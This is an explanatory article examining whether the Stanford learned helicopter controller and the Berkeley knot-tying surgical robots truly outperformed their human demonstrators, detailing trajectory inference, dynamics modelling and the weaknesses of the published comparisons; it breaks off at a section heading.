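# Did learned helicopter and surgical-robot controllers outperform the people who taught them?

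## The claims and the terms needed to judge them

Learning from demonstration is a family of methods in robotics and machine learning. A person performs a task, a computer records the performance, and a program uses the recording to make a machine do the same task. Engineers use these methods for skills that people can show more easily than they can describe. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. Human performances contain mistakes, which a machine that learns from them could repeat. Between 2008 and 2010, researchers at Stanford University and the University of California, Berkeley, reported two machines that outdid what people had shown them.

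The Stanford machine was a radio-controlled model helicopter. For *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008) recorded an expert pilot, Garett Oku, flying aerobatic manoeuvres. They estimated the flight path he had been aiming at and had a computer fly it. In the abstract they claimed that "in all cases" the helicopter's performance "exceeds that of our expert helicopter pilot's demonstrations". In the introduction they described the computer controllers as "the first to perform as well, and often even better, than our expert pilot". This second claim compares the controllers with the pilot himself rather than with his recorded flights, and it is only that they were "often" better.

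The Berkeley claim comes from *Superhuman performance of surgical tasks by robots using iterative learning* (2010), a conference paper on laboratory robots built for surgical work. People guided the robots through two motions, a figure eight and a two-handed knot, and a program then ran a smoothed version of each at gradually rising speed. The authors reported trajectories "7 to 10 times faster than the best human-guided trajectories" and wrote that the approach had the potential for "superhuman performance in terms of speed and smoothness". Pieter Abbeel worked on both the helicopter and the surgical robots, and his slides, *Apprenticeship Learning for Autonomous Flight and Surgical Robotics* (2011), present them as two uses of one approach.

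### Demonstrations, controllers and models

A demonstration is a recording of a person performing a task once, which researchers give to a learning system as data. The demonstrator is the person who performs the task. A driver who parks a car five times while a computer logs every movement is one demonstrator supplying five demonstrations. At each moment, the log records the machine's state (where it is and how it is moving) and the action (the command the person gave). *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (Abbeel, Coates and Ng, 2010) describes the helicopter's state by its position, orientation, velocity and rate of rotation. Of the four controls that make up the action, two tip the helicopter forwards, backwards or sideways, one turns its nose, and one changes the thrust of the main rotor.

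A controller is the program that turns measurements of a machine's state into commands to its motors or control surfaces. In a self-parking car, the controller uses the distance to the kerb to set the steering angle many times a second.

Most of these controllers also need a target trajectory and a dynamics model. The target trajectory is the sequence of positions, orientations and speeds that the controller tries to follow, including when the machine should reach each point. The dynamics model is a mathematical prediction of how the machine will move, given its present state and the command sent to it. For a car, it might predict where the car will be in half a second at a given speed and steering angle. The controller needs such predictions to choose one steering angle over another.

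The target trajectory and the dynamics model depend on each other. A trajectory is useful only if the machine can physically follow it, and checking that requires a dynamics model. Such a model is fairly easy to write down for a car, but not for a helicopter. Abbeel and colleagues pointed out that no textbook model accurately predicts a helicopter's motion from its dimensions and specifications, so engineers must learn at least part of the model from flight data. A pilot's demonstrations can therefore provide evidence of both where the helicopter should go and how it responds.

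### Copying actions and recovering aims

Imitation learning trains a system to produce the demonstrator's action in each situation. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, fits a function from the states recorded in the log to the actions the demonstrator took in them. A clone of the parking driver would follow a rule such as "with the rear bumper this far from the car behind, turn the wheel this much", which makes no reference to kerbs or the purpose of parking.

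Apprenticeship learning uses the same recordings to learn the goal, the target trajectory or the dynamics model, and a program then computes a controller from what has been learned. It might learn that all five parking attempts end close to the kerb and parallel to it, and how the car responds to the wheel. The program then calculates steering commands, which may be ones the driver never gave.

When a program has to learn a goal, researchers usually write the goal as a reward function, a numerical score of how good a state or action is, which the program tries to maximise. Inferring this function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) illustrates the advantage with a very talented player of the board game Go. A program that only imitates the player has nothing to copy if it reaches a losing position unlike any in the recorded games.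 If the program has instead inferred that the player was trying to win, it can practise from such positions by trial and error and learn things about Go that the recorded games do not contain.

Researchers separated aims from actions before the helicopter work began. Suc and Bratko's *Problem Decomposition for Behavioural Cloning*, on programs that copied human machine operators, reported that copying actions directly often produced brittle controllers. Learning the operator's trajectories and the system's dynamics separately usually worked better.

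Authors use these terms differently. *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation* (2019) treats "apprenticeship learning" as another name for inverse reinforcement learning. That definition would exclude the helicopter, because Coates and colleagues extracted a trajectory, not a reward function. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) includes the helicopter among its worked examples of imitation learning. Abbeel and colleagues used "apprenticeship learning" in the broad sense given above, which covers learning both the task and the dynamics. Whether a system copies actions or computes new ones matters more than the label.

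### Why a perfect copier can at best equal its teacher

Behavioural cloning has a built-in limit that follows from how the clone is trained. In state s, the demonstrator takes action a with probability d(a | s), and the clone takes it with probability c(a | s). In the formula given in *Physical AI*, training adjusts c to minimise the average of −log c(a | s) over the recorded pairs of states and actions. With unlimited data, the minimum is where c equals d in every state the demonstrator visits. The formula has no term for whether an action was good, so a late turn of the wheel counts as much as a well-timed one.

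If the perfect clone and the demonstrator start from the same states in the same machine, they choose actions with the same probabilities. The same action has the same physical effect for both, so every later state also has the same probabilities. Each possible run of the task is therefore as likely under the clone as under the demonstrator. Any score, such as distance from the kerb, time taken or scratches on the wheels, must then have the same average for both over many runs, bad attempts included.

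Real clones usually perform worse than their demonstrators. A small error puts the machine in a state slightly different from any in the recordings. The clone has less relevant data there, so it makes more errors, and the errors compound. A clone can therefore predict the demonstrator's next action very well on recorded data and still fail when it controls the machine.

An imitator can outperform its teacher if it departs from the teacher's behaviour in a helpful direction. *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations* (2025) states the common view among researchers that imitation learning "cannot surpass demonstrator performance", which is true of perfect copies but not of everything called imitation. Suppose that at a certain point a driver turns the wheel on time in nine attempts out of ten and late in the tenth. A perfect clone is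 also late one time in ten, but a program that always picks the most frequent action is never late. *Transcendence* (2024) gives a formal version of this point for models trained on many experts. A model that reproduces the experts' mixture of actions cannot beat the best of them, but one that favours the likeliest action, in effect taking a majority vote, can do so if that action is better than what any single expert would do. Researchers who cloned human operators in the 1990s had already seen clones outperform the operators, and called this the clean-up effect.

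The proviso separates random error from shared error, a distinction that matters for much of the later evidence. Random error differs from one demonstration to the next, so it tends to cancel when a program combines many of them. Combining demonstrations does not remove an error they all share, so if the driver always turns the wheel late, the program will learn to turn late too.

Inferring a goal does not automatically remove the limit either. Shah, Agadakos and colleagues noted in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) that one well-known method of inverse reinforcement learning matches the average features of the demonstrations, which guarantees only their average performance. To do better, a system has to use the inferred goal to choose behaviour that differs from the demonstrations.

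### Three meanings of "better than the demonstrator"

The driver's five recorded attempts leave the car 40, 35, 30, 25 and 20 centimetres from the kerb, and a controller that has learned from them parks 18 centimetres away. It is better than both the average of the recorded demonstrations, which is 30 centimetres, and the best of them.

The demonstrator made those recordings in a borrowed car at the end of a working day. In her own car, with time to spare, she can stop 12 centimetres from the kerb, so the controller is not better than the demonstrator at her best. An improved version that stopped at 10 centimetres would beat her best, but it would still not be better than every human, because a local driving instructor reliably stops at 5.

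The recordings of the demonstrations are enough to test whether a controller outperformed those demonstrations. Showing that it outperformed the demonstrator's best requires trials in which she makes a real effort under good conditions and is measured on the same quantity as the machine. Showing that it is better than any human requires finding the people who are best at the task and comparing it with them, because a comparison with one skilled person cannot establish that claim.

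A person's recorded demonstrations can fall far short of their best. Shah and colleagues drew on the theory of satisficing, which holds that people facing a hard task settle for behaviour they find acceptable. Their example is a novice who lands a simulated spacecraft slowly and jerkily and is content not to have crashed. Cognitive scientists make a related distinction between competence (what someone is able to do) and performance (what they do on an occasion), and *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* applies it to comparisons of people with machines.

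The helicopter paper's abstract makes a claim only about the recordings, but the phrase "than our expert pilot" in its introduction reads like a claim about the pilot himself. The knot-tying paper has "superhuman" in its title, which suggests a comparison with all humans, but its figure of 7 to 10 times is relative to the best human-guided motions of the same robot. *Robot Autonomy for Surgery*, a 2017 survey, broadens that comparison by describing the executions as faster and smoother "compared to a human".

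Later work from the same university suggests that the 2010 result was narrower. Hwang, Thananjeyan and colleagues (2020), in *Superhuman Surgical Peg Transfer Using Depth-Sensing and Deep Recurrent Neural Networks*, again used the word "superhuman", this time for a standard training exercise in which surgeons move small objects between pegs. The work came from Ken Goldberg's laboratory. In *Goldberg’s AUTOLab reports significant advance in robotic surgery*, an article from the University of California research institute CITRIS, Goldberg and Hwang called the peg-transfer result the first instance, as far as they knew, of a robot outperforming a human in a surgery-related training task. Goldberg had also worked on the knot-tying robots, so he apparently did not count the 2010 result as an earlier instance.

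### Five questions for every case

Claims that a machine outperforms people tend to describe the machine in much more detail than the people. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that this is true of AI research in general, where critics examine the artificial system closely but seldom ask who the people in the comparison were or how they were scored. It also argues that critics judge machines against an inflated idea of human ability. In robotics it is at least as easy to underestimate people, since an awkward recording set-up can make a skilled person look slow. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, argued that accurate claims about algorithms depend on measuring human performance with equal rigour. Five questions cover most of what a reader needs to judge these claims.

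1. Who demonstrated, and through what interface? Oku flew with a standard hobby radio transmitter, the tool of his craft, and the computer sent its own commands through a port on the back of the same kind of device. The knot-tying motions were "backdriven", which means that a person moved the robot's arms and the arms turned their own motors. A surgeon's bare hands, or teleoperation (steering a robot from a console or hand controller), might give quite different times.

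2. What did the researchers measure? The parking controller that wins on distance from the kerb may take three minutes to get there. Speed and smoothness, the two quantities in the knot-tying claim, describe the motion of the arms. They leave open whether the knot holds.

3. Who judged? A ruler settles the distance to a kerb, but the quality of an aerobatic flip is partly a matter of taste. Abbeel and colleagues reported that their pilot agreed that the controller flew better "than he could in his demonstrations". He knew the manoeuvres intimately, and he was also a member of the project.

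4. What did the system get besides demonstrations? Coates and colleagues added advice, for instance that a good flip stays in one place, and they improved the dynamics model with data from the helicopter's own flights. In the knot-tying work the drive towards higher speed came from the researchers. An exact copy of a slow motion is slow, so no amount of faithful copying could have produced a sevenfold gain.

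5. How far could conditions vary? Abbeel's slides list among the limits of the surgical robots that their skill was "specific to initial conditions" and that the robots were "blind". The helicopter coped with more: Abbeel and colleagues saw it complete manoeuvres in winds of about 20 miles per hour, and further learning from flight data corrected for modest changes in the aircraft. The pilot's range was wider still. Live Science's *Robot Helicopter Teaches Itself How to Fly* quotes a remark that Oku could pick up any helicopter, even one he had never seen, and fly aerobatics with it.

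## How the Stanford helicopter derived a better flight path than any it was shown

A pilot who repeats an aerobatic manoeuvre makes somewhat different mistakes each time, and the Stanford method depends on this. Coates, Abbeel and Ng argued in *Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Demonstrations*, a short abstract that preceded the 2008 paper, that several flights that are "suboptimal in different ways" may together contain enough information to reconstruct the flight the pilot was attempting.

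Abbeel and colleagues set out the full procedure in 2010:

1. The pilot flies for 20 minutes, and the researchers fit a crude dynamics model to the recording.
2. The pilot demonstrates the manoeuvre about ten times. The researchers keep the better flights, typically about five.
3. A program infers one target trajectory from these flights, as an estimate of what the pilot intended.
4. The program uses the same flights to fit a more accurate dynamics model for each moment of the manoeuvre.
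5. A controller flies the target trajectory, replanning the next two seconds 20 times a second.
6. If the result is not good enough, the researchers use the data from that flight to improve the dynamics model, and the helicopter tries again.

The recording from the first step serves for every manoeuvre. Teaching the helicopter a new one took less than an hour.

### A crude model from 20 minutes of flying

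During the 20 minutes, a computer logged the helicopter's state and the pilot's commands 100 times a second. The pilot included some abrupt stick movements, which reduced the amount of flying the researchers needed. They then fitted equations that predict the helicopter's acceleration from its present motion and the four control settings. In simplified form, the equation for rolling sideways is:

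rate of change of roll rate = B × roll rate + C × stick position + D + noise

The flight data determine the numbers B, C and D. B describes how quickly a roll dies away, C how strongly the stick affects the roll, and D a constant tendency to roll one way. Five similar equations describe the other two rotations and the motion along three axes.

These equations treat each control as affecting only one axis and ignore the motion of the air stirred up by the rotor. The model was good enough for hovering and slow flight, but in some aerobatic manoeuvres its prediction of vertical acceleration was wrong by up to 3 g, three times the acceleration due to gravity. It was still sufficient for inferring the target trajectory, because the demonstrations show how the helicopter moves during the manoeuvre.

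### The trouble with a plain average

Coates and colleagues explained why the five flights cannot be combined by averaging the helicopter's position, orientation and controls at each second of the recordings. The pilot flies at a different pace each time, and the averaged path does not obey the helicopter's dynamics.

Suppose a pilot flies two perfect loops with a radius of 10 metres, but the second runs a quarter of a turn behind the first. Averaging the two positions at each moment gives a loop with a radius of about 7 metres, which the pilot neither flew nor intended. If the second loop runs half a turn behind, the average is a single point at the centre of the circle.

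Even if the timing of the recordings matched, averaging them could produce a flight that no real helicopter could fly. Suppose that at the same point in two flights the helicopter holds its height, tilted 30 degrees to the left in one and 30 degrees to the right in the other. When a helicopter tilts, only part of its rotor's thrust points upwards, so in both flights the thrust must be about 15 per cent greater than the helicopter's weight. The average of the two recordings is a level helicopter that does not climb despite the extra thrust.

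The researchers had seen how impossible targets affect a controller in earlier work, when they wrote target trajectories by hand. The resulting flips and rolls reached only novice level. In the tic-toc, the helicopter rocks backwards and forwards with its tail pointing at the ground. Hand-written targets for this maneuver failed repeatedly, but the trajectory inferred from demonstrations worked on the first attempt.

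### One hidden flight behind the recordings

Coates and colleagues solved both problems with a generative model, which is a mathematical description of how the recorded data could have been produced. They assumed that the pilot meant to fly one hidden trajectory and that every demonstration was a distorted recording of it. A program then worked backwards from the recordings to find the trajectory that best explained them.

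Let z(t) be the hidden trajectory at moment t, including the control settings as well as the helicopter's position, orientation and speeds. Let yₖ(j) be the j-th record in the log of demonstration k. Leaving advice aside for the moment, the core of the model is two equations:

z(t + 1) = f(z(t)) + b(t) + noise

yₖ(j) = z(τₖ(j)) + dₖ(j) + noise

The first equation makes the hidden trajectory follow the dynamics. The function f is the crude model, which predicts the helicopter's next state from its current one, and b(t) is a correction for the model's errors. The program estimates b(t) by comparing each record in the logs with f's prediction from the previous record. If the helicopter sinks faster than predicted at the same point in every flight, the program includes the extra sinking in b(t). The correction can change only slowly over time.

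The second equation describes how each demonstration departs from the hidden trajectory, and it allows for three kinds of distortion.

The index τₖ(j) gives the time step of the hidden trajectory that corresponds to record j of demonstration k. The hidden trajectory has twice as many time steps as the average demonstration, so the average pace is two steps per record. A demonstration may advance by one, two or three steps per record, so its records can still be matched to the hidden trajectory if the pilot flies any part of the manoeuvre at between half and one and a half times the average pace.

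The term dₖ(j) stands for drift, the helicopter's slow wandering from where it should be. Each flight has its own drift, which changes by a small random amount at each step, and the researchers applied it only to position. Drift needs a separate term because position errors persist. A helicopter 3 metres too far north will still be about 3 metres too far north a tenth of a second later. Without the drift term, the program would count each position reading as new evidence that the pilot had meant to be further north.

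The noise term covers whatever remains, both the pilot's momentary errors and sensor inaccuracies. The cameras that tracked the helicopter were accurate to about 25 centimetres at 40 metres.

The 2008 paper mostly calls the hidden trajectory "ideal", while the 2010 paper mostly calls it "intended". "Intended" fits the equations better, because they don't measure how good a trajectory is as aerobatics. Solving them gives a flyable path from which the demonstrations deviate in the ways the model allows. This is the path the pilot intended only if his errors vary from flight to flight.

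### Fitting the timing and the path in turn

At the start, the researchers know neither the hidden trajectory nor how the timing of each demonstration lines up with it. Either would be fairly easy to calculate from the other, so the program alternates between estimating one and estimating the other.

The program begins by stretching every demonstration evenly to the length of the hidden trajectory. It then estimates the trajectory with a Kalman smoother, a standard tool for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements. For each moment, the smoother finds a compromise between the positions in the aligned demonstrations and those the dynamics allow, given the moments before and after. The program then measures how far the demonstrations still differ from the estimate and adjusts the sizes of the noise terms to match. If the flights agree closely on orientation but vary widely in position,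 orientation gets more weight in the next round.

Next, the program holds the trajectory fixed and improves the timing by a procedure called dynamic time warping. Speech researchers developed it to match a word spoken slowly with the same word spoken quickly. For each demonstration, the program fills in a table of scores:

best(j, t) = fit(j, t) + the largest value of [best(j − 1, t′) + log P(t′ → t)]

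Here fit(j, t) measures how well record j matches moment t of the trajectory. The earlier moment t′ is one, two or three steps before t, and P(t′ → t) is the probability of a step of that size. Each entry in the table holds the score of the best match for all records up to j, with record j at moment t. When the table is complete, the program traces the best match from the end to the beginning. It then updates the probabilities of the three step sizes, reruns the smoother with the new timing, and repeats the cycle until the results settle.

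This alternation is not guaranteed to find the best overall answer. Abbeel and colleagues acknowledged that the time-warping step uses only the single most likely trajectory and could in principle make the overall fit worse, though it worked very well in their experiments. They also had to avoid a degenerate solution. If the program chose the trajectory and the noise sizes together, it could pick a path that follows the crude model exactly and set the noise in the dynamics to zero. This solution would have infinite likelihood but almost nothing to do with what the pilot flew. The program therefore averages over all possible hidden trajectories while it estimates the noise sizes, and picks a single trajectory only at the end.

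On their project page, Coates and colleagues posted animations of the demonstrations before and after alignment, with the inferred trajectory drawn as a white helicopter. The clearest improvement is in the loops of the airshow, a continuous sequence of manoeuvres. The inferred loops are rounder and more consistent than the pilot's, although nothing in the program specified that loops should be round. The researchers supported this with a plot rather than a measurement of roundness.

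### Which of the pilot's errors cancel

Averaging five imperfect flights can produce a path better than any of them. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the flights are already aligned in time and each is typically off by 1 metre north or south, independently of the others. When the program averages the five positions, errors to the north partly cancel errors to the south. The typical error of an average of n such flights is 1/√n metres, or about 0.45 metres for five flights.

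Now suppose that the pilot also has a habit of flying 0.8 metres too far north at this point in the manoeuvre. All five flights share that error, so their average contains the whole of it. Independent errors combine as the sides of a right-angled triangle do, by adding their squares:

total error = √(0.8² + 1²/5) = √(0.64 + 0.20) ≈ 0.92 metres

A single flight with both kinds of error is typically off by √(0.64 + 1), or about 1.28 metres. Averaging still reduces the error, but much less than before, and including more flights reduces it only slightly further.

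| Flights averaged | Typical error with random error only | Typical error with a shared 0.8 m offset as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 m | 1.28 m |
| 5 | 0.45 m | 0.92 m |
| 20 | 0.22 m | 0.83 m |
| 100 | 0.10 m | 0.81 m |

However many flights the pilot makes, the total never falls below 0.8 metres.

At any given moment, one of the five flights may well be closer to the intended position than their average is. But the closest flight changes from moment to moment, and no one can tell from the recordings which it is. Each flight accumulates its own errors, so over the whole manoeuvre the average path can be better than the best single flight.

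Besides averaging, the real algorithm uses neighbouring moments and the dynamics, which can reduce random error further. These do not help in the same way with an error shared by all the flights. If the pilot flies 0.8 metres too far north all five times, the dynamics give no reason to reject that path, because the helicopter can fly it. The drift terms do not remove the offset either, because a hidden trajectory that lies further north is a simpler and more likely explanation than five separate drifts that all happen to go north.

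The method therefore removes variations in pace, momentary slips, and drift that changes direction from flight to flight. It keeps the pilot's habits, such as always leaving a loop slightly too low.

The correction b(t) in the dynamics also retains what all the flights have in common, which is much safer there than in the path. The same helicopter flying the same manoeuvre is subject to the same physics, so a consistent gap between prediction and flight almost certainly reflects something real about the machine. A consistent feature of the path could reflect either the pilot's intention or his habit, and there is no way to tell which from the recordings.

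### Advice about what a good manoeuvre looks like

To deal with errors that all the flights shared, the researchers also told the program some of what the pilot knew about how each manoeuvre should look. In their early abstract they described this as a way to "take out known expert flaws". Their example was the in-place flip, during which even an expert tends to drift from his starting point.

A piece of advice enters the model as though it were one more measurement of the hidden trajectory. For flips, rolls and tic-tocs, which should stay in one place, it takes this form, where p(z(t)) is the helicopter's position:

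0 = p(z(t)) + noise

The equation sets the position to zero, and the size of the noise determines how strictly the program applies this. Some allowance is necessary because no helicopter can flip without drifting a little.

For the first of two airshows, the researchers added advice about planes. Vertical loops should lie in a single vertical plane, as should two other manoeuvres, the stall-turn and the split-S. The hurricane, a fast backwards circle, should lie in a horizontal plane. The corresponding equation is:

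c = N · p(z(t)) + noise

N is the direction perpendicular to the plane, and c sets how far along that direction the plane lies. The helicopter can move freely within the plane, but the program treats any movement out of it as unlikely.

In the earlier illustration, the average of the five flights has a random error of 0.45 metres and a shared error of 0.8 metres. The program can estimate the random error from the scatter between flights, but it cannot detect the shared error. Suppose the researchers tell it that the correct position is zero, give or take 0.3 metres. If it weights the two sources by their apparent reliability, it gives the advice about 69 per cent of the weight and the flights 31 per cent. The shared error shrinks to about 0.25 metres, and the total error falls from 0.92 to about 0.28 metres. A hundred extra flights could not have done that, because they would have had the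 same shared error. The gain depends on the advice being right, since wrong advice would pull the path away from the correct position just as strongly.

Such advice is human supervision beyond the demonstrations. Abbeel and colleagues compared it to what an instructor tells a novice pilot, and it may contain information that is in none of the recordings. The inferred flip stays in one place partly because people told the program that it should. The loops' roundness came from the demonstrations, and much of their flatness when seen from above came from the advice.

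The algorithm can also run without advice. Sevaldson (2012), in *Trajectory Learning for Highly Aerobatic Unmanned Aerial Vehicle*, applied it to a fixed-wing model aeroplane and gave it only demonstrations of two manoeuvres: straight, level flight and a vertical hover, in which the aeroplane hangs from its propeller. Sevaldson reported that the algorithm learned the trajectory the pilot had intended for both. This is useful evidence from outside the Stanford group, although both manoeuvres are far simpler than an airshow and the project did not have the aeroplane fly the inferred paths by itself.

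### Choosing and editing the demonstrations

The researchers also supplied information by discarding about half of the flights, because judging which flights were good requires knowing what the manoeuvre should look like. Abbeel and colleagues wrote that typically about five of the ten were "reasonably high performance", and gave no further criterion. Sevaldson also selected good demonstrations before running the algorithm.

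The equations suggest that this step was useful because the model uses the same set of noise sizes for every demonstration, so it cannot give a poor flight less weight. Suppose, for illustration, that five flights have random errors of 1 metre and five worse ones have random errors of 2 metres. Averaging all ten gives a typical error of 0.50 metres, slightly worse than the 0.45 metres from the good five alone. Selection may matter more when a flight goes wrong in a way the model does not describe, for instance if the pilot abandons a manoeuvre halfway through.

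In two cases the researchers went further and changed the task. One was auto-rotation, an emergency landing without engine power in which air flowing up through the rotor keeps it turning. For the flare, the final pull-up that slows the helicopter before it touches down, they used the pilot's single best example rather than combining several flights, and slowed it so that the helicopter would end with no forward speed.

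The researchers changed the path themselves because they recognised that the safest landing for the computer was different from the safest landing for the pilot. The pilot could judge the helicopter's height above the ground more accurately than its sensors could, so he preferred to come in fast and convert the speed into rotor rotation at exactly the right moment. The computer could measure rotor speed more accurately than the pilot and keep it steady during the descent, so it did not need to arrive so fast.

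The other case was a manoeuvre called chaos, in which the helicopter flips repeatedly in place while spinning rapidly about its vertical axis. It is among the hardest manoeuvres for human pilots to learn. The helicopter flew it after demonstrations of ordinary in-place flips but none of chaos itself. To make this possible, the researchers redesigned the controller to follow the tilt of the rotor and ignore the direction of the nose, then set a constant spin of 320 degrees per second. The flight went well beyond what the pilot had demonstrated for it, but the spin was added by the researchers rather than the algorithm.

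### A separate dynamics model for each moment

The crude model was not accurate enough to fly the target trajectory, but the researchers could use the aligned demonstrations to correct it. Abbeel explained in his slides that the model's errors look irregular when the flights are compared by clock time but are clearly consistent once the flights are aligned. The model omits things the researchers could not easily measure, such as air movement and delays in the motors that move the control surfaces. When the helicopter repeats a path, these influences tend to be the same at each point as they were before. Abbeel compared this to muscle memory in people.

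The program therefore fits a separate model for each moment of the manoeuvre. Each model has the same form as the crude one but its own values for the coefficients. To fit the model for moment t, the program weights every record from the demonstrations by how close its moment t′ is to t:

weight = exp(−(t − t′)² / σ²)

The researchers usually set σ between one and two seconds. With σ at one second, a record from exactly the right moment has a weight of 1, a record one second away has a weight of 0.37, and a record two seconds away has a weight of 0.02.

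A more precise method would also give extra weight to records in which the helicopter was in a similar state, but the program would then have to fit the model during the flight. There was no time for that, because the controller used its dynamics model about 52,000 times a second. Models that depend only on the moment in the flight can all be fitted before take-off.

Each local model is based on a narrow range of data. Flights through the same second of the same manoeuvre are much alike, so they contain little information about how the helicopter would respond if it were doing something different. The researchers dealt with this by adjusting each local model partway towards the crude model, which came from more varied flying. Even so, the local models are designed for flight close to the target trajectory.

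### Flying the inferred path

The researchers wrote the controller's reward function themselves instead of inferring it from the demonstrations. It deducts points for distance from the target trajectory, for commands that differ from the inferred ones, and for sudden changes of command. Deductions grow with the square of the deviation, so the deduction for a 2-metre error is four times that for a 1-metre error. Abbeel and colleagues found that a fairly wide range of reward functions worked well, probably because the inferred trajectory was very close to one the helicopter could fly. Results had often been much more sensitive to the choice of reward function when the target trajectory was written by hand.

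The program chooses commands with a version of the linear quadratic regulator, a standard method in control engineering. The method gives an exact formula for the best correction to any deviation if the penalties are squares and the machine's response is linear, meaning that it changes in proportion to the machine's state and the commands. Because a helicopter's response is not linear, the program treats it as approximately linear around the current plan, solves for the best commands, and repeats the process around the improved plan.

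Before take-off, the program does this for the whole manoeuvre and stores an estimate, for every moment, of the total penalty still to come if the helicopter is off course by a given amount. During the flight, it recalculates from the helicopter's actual state 20 times a second, planning the next two seconds in detail and using the stored estimate for everything after that. If the new calculation does not settle in time, the controller uses the commands it worked out before take-off.

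The controller planned two seconds ahead because the computer could finish that calculation in time. Five seconds would have been ideal, since in simulation the helicopter usually returned all the way to its path in that time, compared with about 80 per cent of the way in two seconds. On a calm day, the helicopter completed an airshow with no replanning, though less accurately. Wind made replanning necessary. During one tic-toc, a gust pushed the helicopter so far away that it had to turn through 90 degrees to get back, which Abbeel and colleagues said would not have been possible with the commands calculated in advance.

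After each flight, the researchers could add the new data to the dynamics model and build a new controller within seconds. Inferring the target trajectory again would have taken several minutes, and a tank of fuel lasted only about eight minutes, so they kept the same target and used the time to fly. Repeated flights brought the helicopter closer to that target, nearly halving its position error in the first airshow, but they did not remove any of the pilot's habits that remained in the target.

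## What shows that the helicopter flew better than its pilot

The controller kept the helicopter close to a target trajectory, which was an estimate of what Garett Oku had been trying to fly. To claim that the computer flew better than Oku, the researchers also had to compare its flights with his, which they did mainly by eye.

Abbeel and colleagues plotted three of Oku's demonstrations, the target trajectory and one autonomous flight on the same axes for each of five tasks: rolls, flips, tic-tocs and two airshows, the second with 14 manoeuvres in rapid succession. They concluded from these plots that the computer followed the target "typically more consistently than the expert". Coates and colleagues had published a similar plot of the tic-toc in 2008 and written that their controller "significantly outperforms the expert's demonstrations".

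Such plots are informative for a manoeuvre that should stay in one place, because they make any drift easy to see. But each shows only one autonomous flight, which the researchers chose as representative. One flight can show that the computer held its position through a long series of flips, but not how much its flights vary from day to day, which is part of what "consistently" would normally mean. The researchers also do not explain how they picked the three flights by Oku.

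### What the numbers compare

The helicopter papers also contain several measurements, most of them in the 2010 paper. In 2007, when the helicopter still followed paths that the team wrote by hand, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues published the funnel figures in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*.

| Measurement | Task | What it compares | Figure for a human pilot |
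|---|---|---|---|
| RMS position error fell from 3.29 m to 1.75 m | Airshow 1 | The computer's first flight with its later performance | None |
| Spread in position of 2.3 m against 4.6 m | In-place rolls | The new controller with the team's earlier one | None |
| RMS position error of 1.5 m over 12 circuits | Tail-in funnel | The earlier controller with a hand-written circle | "One or two circuits" at this accuracy, without data |
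| 25 landings without damage | Landing with the engine disengaged | Nothing | None |

The 2008 paper's abstract claims superiority "in all cases", but the paper gives no error figure for Oku on any manoeuvre. Neither does the 2010 paper. Its abstract drops "in all cases" and describes the controllers as performing "as well as, and often even better than" the pilot.

Root mean square (RMS) error is a kind of average distance from the target that gives extra weight to large deviations. If a helicopter is 1, 1 and 4 metres off at three moments, the plain average is 2 metres. The squares of those distances (1, 1 and 16) average 6, and the RMS error is the square root of that, about 2.4 metres. The later airshow figure of 1.75 metres is somewhat more than the helicopter's length of 1.35 metres. It is unknown whether Oku would have done better or worse on the same measure.

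The figures for the rolls are standard deviations, which describe how far the helicopter strayed from its own average position. The earlier controller strayed twice as far as the new one and used more thrust. Unlike the new one, it had a hand-written target and a single dynamics model for the whole manoeuvre, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from the better path and how much from the better model. It also cannot show what the helicopter gained from several demonstrations rather than one. Stanford University's project page lists videos from June 2007 of flips and rolls learned from a single demonstration, but neither paper gives figures for those flights.

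The researchers ranked the earlier controller's rolls well below Oku's. If they were judging by position, Oku's spread was probably less than 4.6 metres. The important comparison is with 2.3 metres, and they could have made it from the same recordings of his rolls that they plotted. It would have been fair, since a standard deviation requires no target trajectory and a pilot flying rolls in place is trying to keep the spread small.

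Abbeel and colleagues gave a figure for human performance on only one task, the tail-in funnel, in which the helicopter flies sideways round a circle with its tail towards the centre. The circle had a radius of 5 metres and the helicopter flew at 5.3 metres per second, so each circuit took about six seconds. The computer kept its RMS error to 1.5 metres for twelve circuits, and they wrote that expert pilots could maintain this for one or two at most. The claim may well be right, since holding the same circle for over a minute is tiring and repetitive, but readers can't check it because the researchers did not identify the pilots or show any of their flights.

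It also isn't evidence for the method of combining demonstrations, because the researchers specified the circle themselves. They used a pilot's flights to learn the helicopter's dynamics and to adjust the reward function. Benedict Tse was the project's pilot then, and Oku took over in November 2006.

### A path the pilot was never asked to follow

Even if the researchers had published Oku's distance from the target, the comparison would have been biased. The controller chooses its commands to keep that distance small. Oku could not have tried to do so, because the program calculated the target from his flights after he had made them.

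A difference in timing alone could make the bias large. The controller's reward function compares the helicopter's position with the target's position at the same instant. A pilot who flew the 5-metre funnel perfectly but one second late would be about 5 metres from the target throughout, more than three times the computer's error, even though the funnel would look flawless to someone watching. A fair measure would first have to align his flight with the target in time, as the program did when it inferred the path.

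The position of a manoeuvre raises a similar problem. A well-formed loop is just as good 3 metres further along the field, but it would then have an error of 3 metres at every point.

Measuring Oku against a path calculated from his own flights would slightly understate his errors, because that path lies closer to those flights than his intended path does. In the simplest case, where the program averages five flights with independent errors of 1 metre each, a typical flight is √(1 − 1/5), or about 0.89 metres, from the average. Any error he repeated on all five flights would not be counted at all, because the average would include it too.

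The computer's score has the same limitation. A controller that followed the target perfectly would have an error of zero even if the target reproduced one of Oku's bad habits. Suppose the target is typically 1 metre from the path he intended, and the computer's tracking error of 1.75 metres is independent of that gap. The computer is then typically about √(1.75² + 1²), or 2.0 metres, from the intended path. To show that the computer flew closer to that path than Oku did, the researchers would need to know that his own flights were typically more than 2.0 metres from it.

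These objections matter much less for flips, rolls and tic-tocs than for the airshows. The advice to stay in one place came from Oku's knowledge of these manoeuvres, so a controller that wanders less is better by the pilot's own standard, whatever path the program inferred. Distance from the target is a poorer guide to quality in an airshow, because an audience would not notice many of the deviations.

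### What the pilot thought

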